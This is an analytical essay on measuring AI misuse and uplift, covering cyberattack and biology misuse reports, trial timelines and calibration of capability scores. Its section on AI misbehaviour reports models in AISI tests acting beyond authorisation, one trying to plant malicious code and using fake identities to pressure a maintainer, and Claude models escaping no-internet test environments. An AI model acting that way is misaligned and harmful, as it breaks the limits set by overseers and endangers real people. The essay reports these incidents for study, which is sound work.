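This score measures overall risk, not uplift. An account can gain points because its user is skilled or plainly malicious, even if Claude made little difference. Nobody compared these attackers with similar ones who had no AI. Claude graded the users' technical skill, but leaving that grade out hardly changed the ranking.

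The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, since its 95% confidence interval is about 16 to 29 percentage points if the accounts were split evenly between the two periods. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection, which the interval does not account for, may have contributed.

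For changes in detection to explain the whole rise, with no change in the real mix of attackers, riskier accounts would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. Some real increase in risk therefore seems likely, but the data can't show how much.

The attackers' use of Claude changed much less than their scores did. The typical account used it for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Attackers mostly wanted help preparing, and 67% of them used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, although those accounts had some of the highest scores. Use shifted modestly towards live attacks in the second half, when searches for user accounts on victims' systems rose by 8.9% and tool-building fell by 12%.

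Guru and colleagues also conclude that more attackers are using AI. That may well be true, but their data can't establish it, because the accounts were chosen for how much investigators knew about them.

### An espionage campaign that looked ordinary

One account in the study belonged to a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude Code to existing hacking tools and let it work as an agent. It surveyed targets, broke into systems, searched them and gathered data, often deciding what to try next without waiting for a person. The human operators set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

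It was the only case that Guru and colleagues single out as scoring the maximum of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Across the whole sample, the number of techniques explained only about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

Guru and colleagues attribute the danger to the way the agent linked the steps together, which has no entry in the ATT&CK catalogue. This explanation came after the fact, and the score partly reflects damage investigators already knew about. Still, the case shows that records of real attacks can go out of date, much as benchmarks do. Analysts who counted techniques would have missed how the agent linked the steps because their categories described attacks run by people.

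### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include hacking, fraud, surveillance and biology. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, so their number doesn't indicate how common misuse is.

The company tries to judge uplift, which it defines as how much more harm AI caused than would have happened without it. It looks at speed, scale and depth. Depth seems to mean how far attackers could get into a target. In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A suspected Russian espionage group used agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it.

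Three hours is fast, but the uplift depends on how long the same break-in would have taken without AI. Anthropic's investigators believe that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. They are well placed to make that judgement, but they had no comparison group. ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts, so some of the harm would probably have happened anyway.

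A studio used Claude to run a dating-app scam with more than 4,700 fake personas, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. If a paid worker could handle 1,000 messages a day, the same work would have taken about 170 workers. A criminal business could hire that many people, so AI probably made the scam much cheaper rather than making it possible.

Nearly all the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only one involving its stronger Fable or Mythos classes was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another company's outputs without permission. Anthropic attributes this partly to the stronger models' safeguards. But it also doesn't offer the Mythos models to the general public, and misuse of any new model takes time to develop and discover. Because we can't separate these explanations using the recorded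 cases, it is unclear how much warning the cases can give of future misuse.

### What Anthropic found in biology

The September report also describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its services for biological weapons.

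In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to an unauthorised platform serving dozens of life scientists and banned its accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began using more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. Blocking a request may not prevent the work, and Anthropic cannot see the questions that are sent elsewhere.

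The other cases varied in how much help Claude gave:

- A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour.
- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interference, because Anthropic had designed the filter mainly to keep novices from making known biological weapons.

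Ortutay (2026) reported these findings for the Associated Press in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. "Blocked" describes the first case fairly well, but in the last three, Claude helped and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these projects were misuse, because the same experiment can support a vaccine or a weapon, whereas a break-in at a hospital is plainly a crime. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

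Anthropic concludes from the cases that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls to use Claude in work with possible military uses. It does not present the cases as evidence that biological attacks aided by Claude are imminent. This reading seems right. The cases are evidence of access and interest, but include no attempted attack and no measured gain in anyone's ability to carry one out.

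### Google's threat reports

Google can also see attacks from the victims' side, because its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins. According to CyberInsider, the September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on those investigations, Google's tracking of known attackers and detections on its own services. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the main case. An attacker, apparently seeking money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents dealt with technical problems without an operator.

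In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst John Hultquist suggests that every attacker now uses AI to some extent and has benefited from it. If that is true, calling an attack "AI-assisted" adds very little information. Researchers would also have no current attackers without AI to compare against. METR had a similar problem when it struggled to find developers willing to work without AI.

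By November, Google had found what it believes was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, although someone still had to set it up. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for security fixes in common software, worked out what flaws they repaired and attacked those flaws automatically. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google has stronger evidence of how the system worked than of how much damage it did.

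Google also counted 22 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of 11 a month earlier in 2026 and eight a month in 2025. A jump that large is unlikely to be chance alone, but August is a single month. The count includes flaws that people found without AI, and it depends on how many attacks investigators detected. It also doesn't measure harm, since a flaw might affect one company or thousands.

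### When the AI system itself misbehaves

AI systems can also cause harm that nobody asked for. The best-documented example is the July 2026 incident that led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, an agent used the live internet to target real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation.

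In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within an hour, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

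Unlike the misuse reports, this record includes the total number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. AISI catalogued 19 actions, most of which came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

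The rate also can't be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve without exceeding its scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation to test whether the model had thought the people were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5. A belief that the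 people were simulated is therefore a weak excuse for the model's behaviour, although it remains unclear what the model believed during the original incident.

Similar incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Criminal misuse should be much harder to find, because criminals try to hide what they do and a company seldom has a complete record of it.

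Some of these incidents did affect real systems. Besides Anthropic's four, Otto mentions that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### The PHP flaws

Flaws in the programming language PHP show how hard it can be to tell feared harm from actual harm. Many websites run on PHP, so a serious flaw can put many of them at risk. PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws on 21 October 2026.

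Hundreds of supposed exploits for the flaws appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably generated them. The number of these exploits suggests how much interest the flaws attracted, but not how many websites attackers broke into.

The event looks enormous if one counts the websites that use PHP, and very serious if one counts published exploits, although most of those were useless. Only a count of confirmed break-ins would measure harm from attacks, and that count could rise later as victims discovered earlier break-ins.

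A low count wouldn't show that the fear was unjustified either, because website owners might have installed the fixes before anyone could attack.

An earlier case from Google raises the same difficulty. Google found an attacker who had a zero-day exploit, which it believes AI helped develop, and who planned to use it widely. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. If so, a potentially large attack added almost nothing to the record of observed harm.

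### What the records leave out

Companies may be worst at detecting the most dangerous users. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk attackers often looked ordinary in the type and amount of their activity. Selecting accounts with detailed evidence may also over-represent careless users, though investigators spend more time on cases that seem important.

The 832 accounts could represent many more than 832 people, or fewer. The account behind the smallpox-family grant application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, while the operator of the chikungunya platform returned under new identities.

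To calculate a rate of misuse, researchers would need to know not only how many people misused a model, but also how many users could have, or at least how many tried. If a company's customers and the amount of misuse both doubled, the average customer would be no more likely to misuse the model, but total harm could double. Researchers need the total to judge danger and the rate to judge whether safeguards are improving.

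Each company also sees mainly what happens on its own services. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the 832-account study probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. The automated attack in Google's November report partly used models running on the attackers' own machines, and no AI company's account records would have covered that part. Investigators can still find such attacks through the victims or the attackers' servers, but only after they have left evidence there.

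Even when an attack is detected, AI's contribution may be unclear. A program written by Claude can look much like one written by a person. A company with the chat records can see what the model did, but not what the attacker would have done without it. An investigator working from the victim's side usually has even less evidence.

The companies that publish these records have an interest in how people read them. Ortutay notes that Anthropic was planning a stock-market listing when it published its September report. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify. Google sells threat intelligence, and the page with the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* includes an invitation to book a demonstration.

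A company may want its models to seem powerful and its investigators vigilant, but it also has reason to avoid suggesting that its product caused serious harm. Outside evidence supports some details of Anthropic's account. Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026, which makes it more likely that the attacks happened as Anthropic describes but doesn't confirm how much Claude contributed.

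Repeated coverage of one finding can be mistaken for independent confirmation. OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, contains an AI-written summary of what Google reported. Several news articles and a database entry about the same campaign are one finding from one company, and counting them separately would overestimate both the number of attacks and the strength of the evidence.

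### Why a clean record says little about catastrophe

Records are much better for common harms than for rare ones. If AI greatly increased ordinary fraud, thousands of cases would soon appear, and careful surveys of victims could detect the change even if AI companies missed it. Investigators have almost no cases to count when a catastrophe happens once a decade.

Suppose AI-assisted catastrophes occur at random at an average rate $\lambda$ per year. The chance of seeing none in $T$ years is

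$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

If AI caused one catastrophe per decade on average, there would be an 82% chance of two years without one. Two quiet years are therefore almost as likely with that level of danger as with no danger. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout. Because models improve every few months, the early years would provide very little evidence about the risk in later ones.

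Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal a danger sooner. AISI judged that in several cases in July the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. Knowing this helps defenders find weak points. But nobody yet knows how many such near misses to expect for each successful attack, so a count of them can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

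## Whether direct measures leave enough time to act

A direct measure can be accurate and still come too late. Suppose a company releases a model that could seriously help with an attack. Let $t$ be the time until a trial or a record of misuse reveals the danger, $b$ the time it then takes to build a safeguard, and $m$ the time malicious users need to learn how to exploit the model. The dangerous period lasts about

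$$t + b - m$$

if that is more than zero. People who think direct measures come too late argue that $t$ and $b$ are both long, and that nobody should count on $m$ being longer.

### How the delays add up

A trial takes a long time to prepare. Active Site's team had to design and pilot laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 people. In METR's February 2026 essay, Luca Righetti contrasts that work with the days or few weeks companies typically have between finishing a model's training and planning its release. No trial of this kind can be completed in that time, so people will usually be using the model before anyone has measured how much it helps them.

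Records of misuse depend on even more steps. Attackers have to start using the model, somebody has to notice the attacks, and investigators have to work out whether AI made a difference. The last step can fail even when harm is rising fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, cites a 93% rise in the volume of data stolen by ten major families of ransomware (software that locks or steals files for payment). It says that AI's contribution to this trend was probably secondary to other factors, and that recorded increases in attacks could partly come from better detection. A government that waited for proof that AI was increasing cybercrime could still be waiting years after the increase began.

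Building the safeguard takes months more, as it did for the recent filters on questions about biological and chemical weapons. A company that waited for a trial's result before starting would be unprotected during those months, even if it received the result on the trial's last day.

Attackers also need time to learn to use a new model well. This delay protects the public for a while, but it makes trials less reassuring, because participants have only weeks to learn.

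### The calendars of two large trials

The trials by Active Site and RAND show how long these delays can be.

| | Active Site (biology) | RAND (hacking) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants started | 26 June 2025 | September 2025 |
| Participants finished | 22 August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Results published | 18 February 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| From start to publication | Nearly 8 months | 8 to 9 months |
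| From finish to publication | 6 months | 4 to 5 months |

Active Site's participants worked in the laboratory for only 8 of the 34 weeks between the first session and publication. Four new frontier models came out during those 8 weeks alone. Hong and colleagues sensibly included "mid-2025" in their paper's title, since the result already described a past period when it was published.

A re-test overturned RAND's null result four weeks after it was published. On 28 May, Aguirre and colleagues reported that almost nobody could finish the harder exercises, with or without AI. On 25 June, Sperisen and colleagues reported that an AI agent had solved all of them. One of the two models in the re-test, Claude Opus 4.6, had been public since at least 5 March, when Cotra wrote about its time horizon. It was therefore available at least twelve weeks before RAND published its result.

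The re-test also shows that some direct measures can be quick. RAND had already built the exercises and didn't need to recruit anyone, so it could report on the AI of April 2026 by late June. Delay is mainly a problem for trials with people and for records of misuse, and much less so for tests in which an AI system attacks a simulated target.

Published doubling times are about as long as these gaps. METR's figure for software tasks fell from about seven months to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A company that had planned its safeguards around the eight-month estimate would have had to redo its schedule within three months.

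Nobody knows how much a doubling in the length of software tasks changes what a beginner can do at a laboratory bench. The change could be large, or there could be none until the models stop making some particular mistake. One or two doublings during the eight months in which Active Site's team prepared its results therefore don't mean that the danger doubled once or twice. The doubling times show only that models can change a great deal during the months a trial takes. For the RAND exercises, the re-test is better evidence of how much the change in models mattered, though the models were not the only thing that changed.

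The delay could also be somewhat shorter than publication dates suggest, because a research team that found alarming uplift could warn the developers privately as soon as it had checked the data. Those developers would learn of the result a few months earlier, but regulators, other companies and hospitals would still have to wait for publication.

### The evidence dilemma, and a statement that aged quickly

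The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

The same publication's assessment of cyberattacks is a good example of the second problem. It appeared in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025. It stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack, and explained that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The closest case was the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped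 in at critical decisions.

Both parts of the assessment were out of date by the summer. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished its 32-step simulated attack. Then came reports of real attacks:

- On 5 July, The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) relayed a finding by the security firm Sysdig that an AI agent had run an extortion attack without a person directly steering it.
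- On 13 August, TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* described another operation, built on open-source software.
- On 16 November, Google reported what its analysts believed was the first attack with no human involvement at any stage of the break-in.

Each of the three cases was presented as the first, which shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". In at least the Google case, someone chose the goal or set up the system, and the researchers may have differed on where setting up an attack ends and steering it begins. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" while promoting the company's AI security product. But even if only one of the three cases holds up, the February assessment was out of date by the end of the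 year.

The assessment was accurate about what researchers had reported by its cut-off date, but the absence of reported fully autonomous attacks did not mean that none would happen soon. TechInformed quoted Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, as warning that the lack of such attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find and exploit flaws with less expertise.

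AISI's simulated attack came about three months before the first of the reported real attacks. RAND's trial with people, published less than six weeks before that real attack, found no significant uplift. Defenders would have had some warning from the simulated attacks but none from the human trial. The comparison is a little unfair to RAND, which set out to measure what less-skilled people could do with a chatbot, not what an agent could do alone. Still, it suggests that "direct measures" is too broad a category for judging whether warnings come too late.

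The attacks may also have begun earlier than these dates suggest. Otto reports that the tools in Google's case worked quickly at the expense of stealth and left noisy traces, which makes them easier to find. A stealthier system could have been operating unnoticed for longer.

### What can be said for waiting

The alternative is to act on proxy scales, which can give a warning long before any harm, but nobody knows how long before. In April 2025, a model outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Several developers released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Active Site then tested models from about the same period, without safety filters, and found no significant increase in the number of novices who completed the core tasks.

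This may not have been a false alarm, since the trial could not rule out a doubling of success and did not test experts. The companies also learned how to build and run the filters before they had stronger models. But anyone who took the test score as evidence of imminent danger would have been wrong about the timing, and nobody yet knows how much time to act the 2025 warning gave.

Forecasts based on proxies can also be unstable. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier, and in March Cotra wrote that the forecasts already felt much too conservative. By November, METR's longest figure for a public model was 27 hours. The January forecast therefore looks more accurate than it did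 in March, though the comparison is loose because METR had moved to a harder set of tasks.

Acting on a false alarm does harm. Filters that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate scientists, and delaying a model delays its benefits. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) counts these losses when deciding which dangers justify expensive precautions. The damage a precaution is expected to prevent should exceed its expense plus the benefits people lose while a model is delayed or restricted.

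For irreversible harms, that rule can favour acting on a weak warning. In an invented example, an alarm has a 1% chance of being right, and acting on it costs $200 million but would prevent $100 billion of damage if it is right. Acting prevents $1 billion of damage on average, five times what it costs, even though 99 out of 100 such alarms would be false. This calculation leaves out the trust lost after the first few false alarms, which could be serious if companies and governments stop responding. In a real case, the chance that the alarm is right would also be hard to estimate.

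Another argument for waiting is that small harms often come before large ones. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that is good at fraud. Early cases would probably lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, which could reduce the potential for fraud before the damage became very large. Hacking has partly followed this pattern. Attackers used AI for parts of the work, then for most of it, and then apparently for whole attacks, so observers could see the trend.

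A pandemic might not give the same warning. Failed attempts to make a virus in private could leave little evidence, and the first successful one could spread beyond anyone's control. Karnofsky's list of dangers to prepare for in advance therefore concentrates on those that could do enormous damage even after people saw the capability and adopted countermeasures. The cut-offs are a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion of damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.

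Open weights weaken this second argument less than one might expect. A bank can improve its fraud detection even if no one controls the model criminals use. Defenders still have to adapt in time, though, and a freely available model may spread faster and leave them less time to do so.

The third argument is that a company can restrict a closed model after release. If a trial finds that the model's safeguards are too weak, the company can tighten them within days, provided it has already built better ones. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. But Righetti also says this reasoning fails when a company can't roll back a release, when trials are too far apart, or when the stakes are too high to accept the risk even briefly.

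Open weights are the clearest case of a release that nobody can roll back, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. They also limit what restricting a closed model can achieve. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If the gap were the same in biology, an open model could match a closed one before the results of a trial like Active Site's were reported for the closed one. The open model's developer would need the result before release, so it would have to either delay the release by many months or rely on a faster test.

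### Whose uplift to watch

Active Site studied beginners, as did RAND in much of its trial. Critics argue that even a perfectly timed trial of beginners gives a late warning, because experts will benefit from a dangerous model first. An expert knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and may lack only one technique or piece of knowledge. By the time a beginner can complete the whole process with AI, people with partial training may have been using it for months or years to get past their own obstacles.

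Two past cases support this concern. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a US Army biodefence researcher.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million would try to cause mass death given the means, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, while its 200,000 biology PhDs would be expected to include only 0.2. The 300 could therefore pose the greater total risk even if each had a much smaller chance of success than an expert would.

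This is a good reason to worry about novices, but it doesn't support using novice trials as an alarm. Suppose AI raises the experts' chance of success by 30 percentage points. If each person tries once, 0.2 experts would have 0.06 extra successes on average. The 300 novices would add the same number if their chance rose by only 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. A trial would need about 15,000 novices using AI to have a 95% chance of producing even one such success. On these assumptions, AI could add as much danger through novices as through experts while every affordable trial showed no uplift.

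The example is crude because it assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to kill people, and because it groups together everyone without a doctorate. People with a biology degree or some laboratory experience may matter more than either experts or complete beginners, since there are many of them and they face fewer obstacles than beginners do.

Trials have not settled who benefits first from AI. Biologists gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 test, while novices gained more than technical participants in RAND's hacking trial, but neither comparison is statistically reliable. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited more, but 84% of their participants scored in roughly the lowest third of the experience scale, which left little variation to study.

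Hack The Box has presented its contest as evidence that AI helps weaker teams most, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones. One account is based on the number of solved challenges and the other on speed, which probably explains part of the difference. Since teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, neither account is a good basis for deciding whom to watch.

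Agents could also shorten the delay between experts benefiting and novices doing so, since expertise matters much less when an agent does the entire job. The argument that experts benefit first is therefore stronger for laboratory work, which someone still has to do by hand, than for hacking.

Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these to be substantially harder to run than Active Site's. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success in new research is harder to define than success in following an established method. The work may itself produce dangerous knowledge and needs closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly from one another, though researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, in random order, much as METR did with software developers. But what experts learn on the first task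 may help them with the second.

### Proposals for gaining time

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, and more often later, alongside the quick benchmarks that companies run on every model. Each trial would check whether the benchmarks still mean what people think they mean. Most of the cost of a trial is in setting it up, and adding another model for participants to use is fairly easy. Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. Righetti suggests that companies could pool their contributions or government institutes could run the trials.

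Twice-yearly trials would still leave a considerable lag. If a new trial started every six months and took eight months to publish, the latest published result would cover models that were 8 to 14 months old. Cutting the eight months to four would reduce that to 4 to 10 months. Experienced teams should be able to work faster, and Righetti also raises the possibility of a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models appear. But at the current pace of releases, even the faster schedule would mostly check older models.

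For that reason, the second half of the proposal may matter more. Righetti thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. This takes $b$ out of the sum above, because a company that gets a worrying result could then switch on a finished safeguard instead of starting to design one. Using safeguards early also gives engineers time to fix weaknesses and reduce wrongful refusals. The company may pay for some safeguards it never needs, but models are improving so quickly that it will probably need most of them eventually.

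Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, so a company could have a much stronger model internally without the public knowing. In the interview that Mogensen and Stockton summarise, Cotra suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. This would help most with the danger that AI speeds up AI research, since that could happen inside a company before any release.

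Besides scores, Cotra wants evidence of how AI is changing work inside the companies. One measure would be the share of changes to a company's code that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. This is more informative than the share of code written by AI, which chief executives often cite, because it shows how often people have stopped checking. Cotra would also like to know how much decision-making companies hand over to AI, and to see them run randomised trials when they introduce AI tools to their own staff.

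Companies may not want to share any of this. They could report to an outside body that published only an industry average, but Cotra doubts this would hide much, because with so few companies, people could guess each one's figures. A government agency could collect the data in confidence, as central banks do with financial institutions. Cotra prefers publication because researchers are still working out which indicators matter, and a small agency might struggle to interpret them quickly or to convince others of the danger.

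Newsroom America reports that the heavily redacted November study of research speed at Anthropic set off fears that AI was about to start improving itself without limit. Full publication would have made the study's estimate easier to assess, but it might also have helped competitors speed up their own research.

Karnofsky (2024) proposes deciding in advance what would count as danger and what to do about it, through "if-then" commitments. If a model gains a certain capability, called a tripwire, the company must have certain protections in place or delay the model. One of the six suggested tripwires is the ability to advise a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Another is the ability to help a moderately resourced state develop weapons as well as a top expert team could, so the proposal does not have to choose between novices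 and experts.

For each tripwire, Karnofsky describes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For the first tripwire, this might test whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Active Site's trial came fairly close to this, though its tasks were separate. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could show it is safe, and Karnofsky argues that the company should then assume the danger may be real and act accordingly.

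Most of the time, companies would use cheaper tests for capabilities well short of dangerous ones. A good one checks for an ability a model would need to pass the more expensive limit eval, so the company can skip the limit eval if the model fails. If the model passes, the company has a reason to finish its safeguards and prepare the limit eval.

Karnofsky also suggests a trial that could avoid the delay almost entirely. Researchers would give some novices remote access to a human expert, who would play the part of a future AI adviser. They could then estimate how much an AI of that quality would help novices, before anyone had built one. The trial would probably miss some differences between the expert and an AI, which is always available and can answer far more questions.

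The proposal as a whole calls for caution. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. TechInformed notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents if-then commitments as a response to the evidence dilemma but finds only limited evidence that they work in practice. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of these frameworks are voluntary.

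Since 2024, cheap tests have also lost much of the safety margin they were supposed to provide, because many are now saturated. Companies therefore need either new intermediate tests or expensive trials that take many months. Someone also has to decide how far below the dangerous level of capability to set each new test. Every model will trigger a test that is too easy, while one that is too hard will give its warning too late for anyone to prepare. Choosing well requires some idea of how much harm each score corresponds to, and Karnofsky expects judgement to play a large part in that.

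## Published attempts to link capability scores to harm

Calibration means establishing what a given score implies for uplift or harm. To do this from data, researchers would need several models with both a score and a measurement of uplift or harm, using the same task, similar users and the same comparison group each time. The simplest relationship between the score $x$ and the uplift $u$ is a straight line, $u = a + bx$. A straight line fits any two models perfectly, so researchers would need a third to test whether it predicts anything, and more to test a curve.

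Very few public results pair a model's capability score with a measurement of its uplift. Active Site chose the models for its laboratory trial by their scores on three biology benchmarks, but participants could use all of them, so the trial measured only their combined uplift. RAND's 2024 planning study compared two models with the internet alone and found no clear effect from either. Anthropic's published trials used different tasks. METR's two trials with software developers come closest because they used a similar design with older and newer models, but so many developers avoided working without AI that the second result is unreliable.

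With so little data, researchers have mostly asked people to estimate the link.

### The SaferAI pilot

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published an early attempt in March 2025. Murray and colleagues took one step from their cybercrime scenario, in which a criminal group has to create malicious software and get it running inside a large company. To describe what a model could do, they used Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" hacking challenges, each listed with the fastest human team's time.

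They chose five of the challenges, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed with a model's help if this were the hardest task the model could solve. The experts had to assume that the group had full access to the model, and they received a baseline of a 25% chance of success without AI.

The published estimates were 30% to 35% for models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that solved the whole benchmark. These figures come from only a few experts. SaferAI invited twenty and eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after an hour. Murray and colleagues excluded two of the seven who finished because those two had misunderstood the question. The table gives the average final estimates of seven people for the two easiest tasks (presumably including the two who left) and of five for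 the rest.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The two groups of experts disagreed about what the challenges meant. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model able to solve hard challenges would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malicious software involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles leave out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

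The split among experts makes the 40% to 65% range misleading. For the hardest task, the five final answers were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%, all outside the range. The range describes the uncertainty in an average of two camps, but a reader could easily mistake it for what a typical expert believed.

The answers within each group weren't independent either, because the experts could see and discuss each other's estimates before revising their own. On the last task, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether the challenge resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. The pilot may therefore have collected closer to two independent opinions than five.

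The estimate for models of the time is also indirect. Murray and colleagues drew a curve through the experts' answers, which were not about any particular model, and read off the values for models that could reliably solve tasks of up to roughly half an hour. The experts also never saw the four tasks with longer times than Frog WAF, including one that took the fastest team 24 hours.

All these percentages are judgements, including the 25% baseline, which came from professional forecasters in another study. No criminal group, or anyone standing in for one, tried to make malicious software with or without a model. An interval around the average can show how much the experts differed, but it doesn't measure how far their estimates were from the true values.

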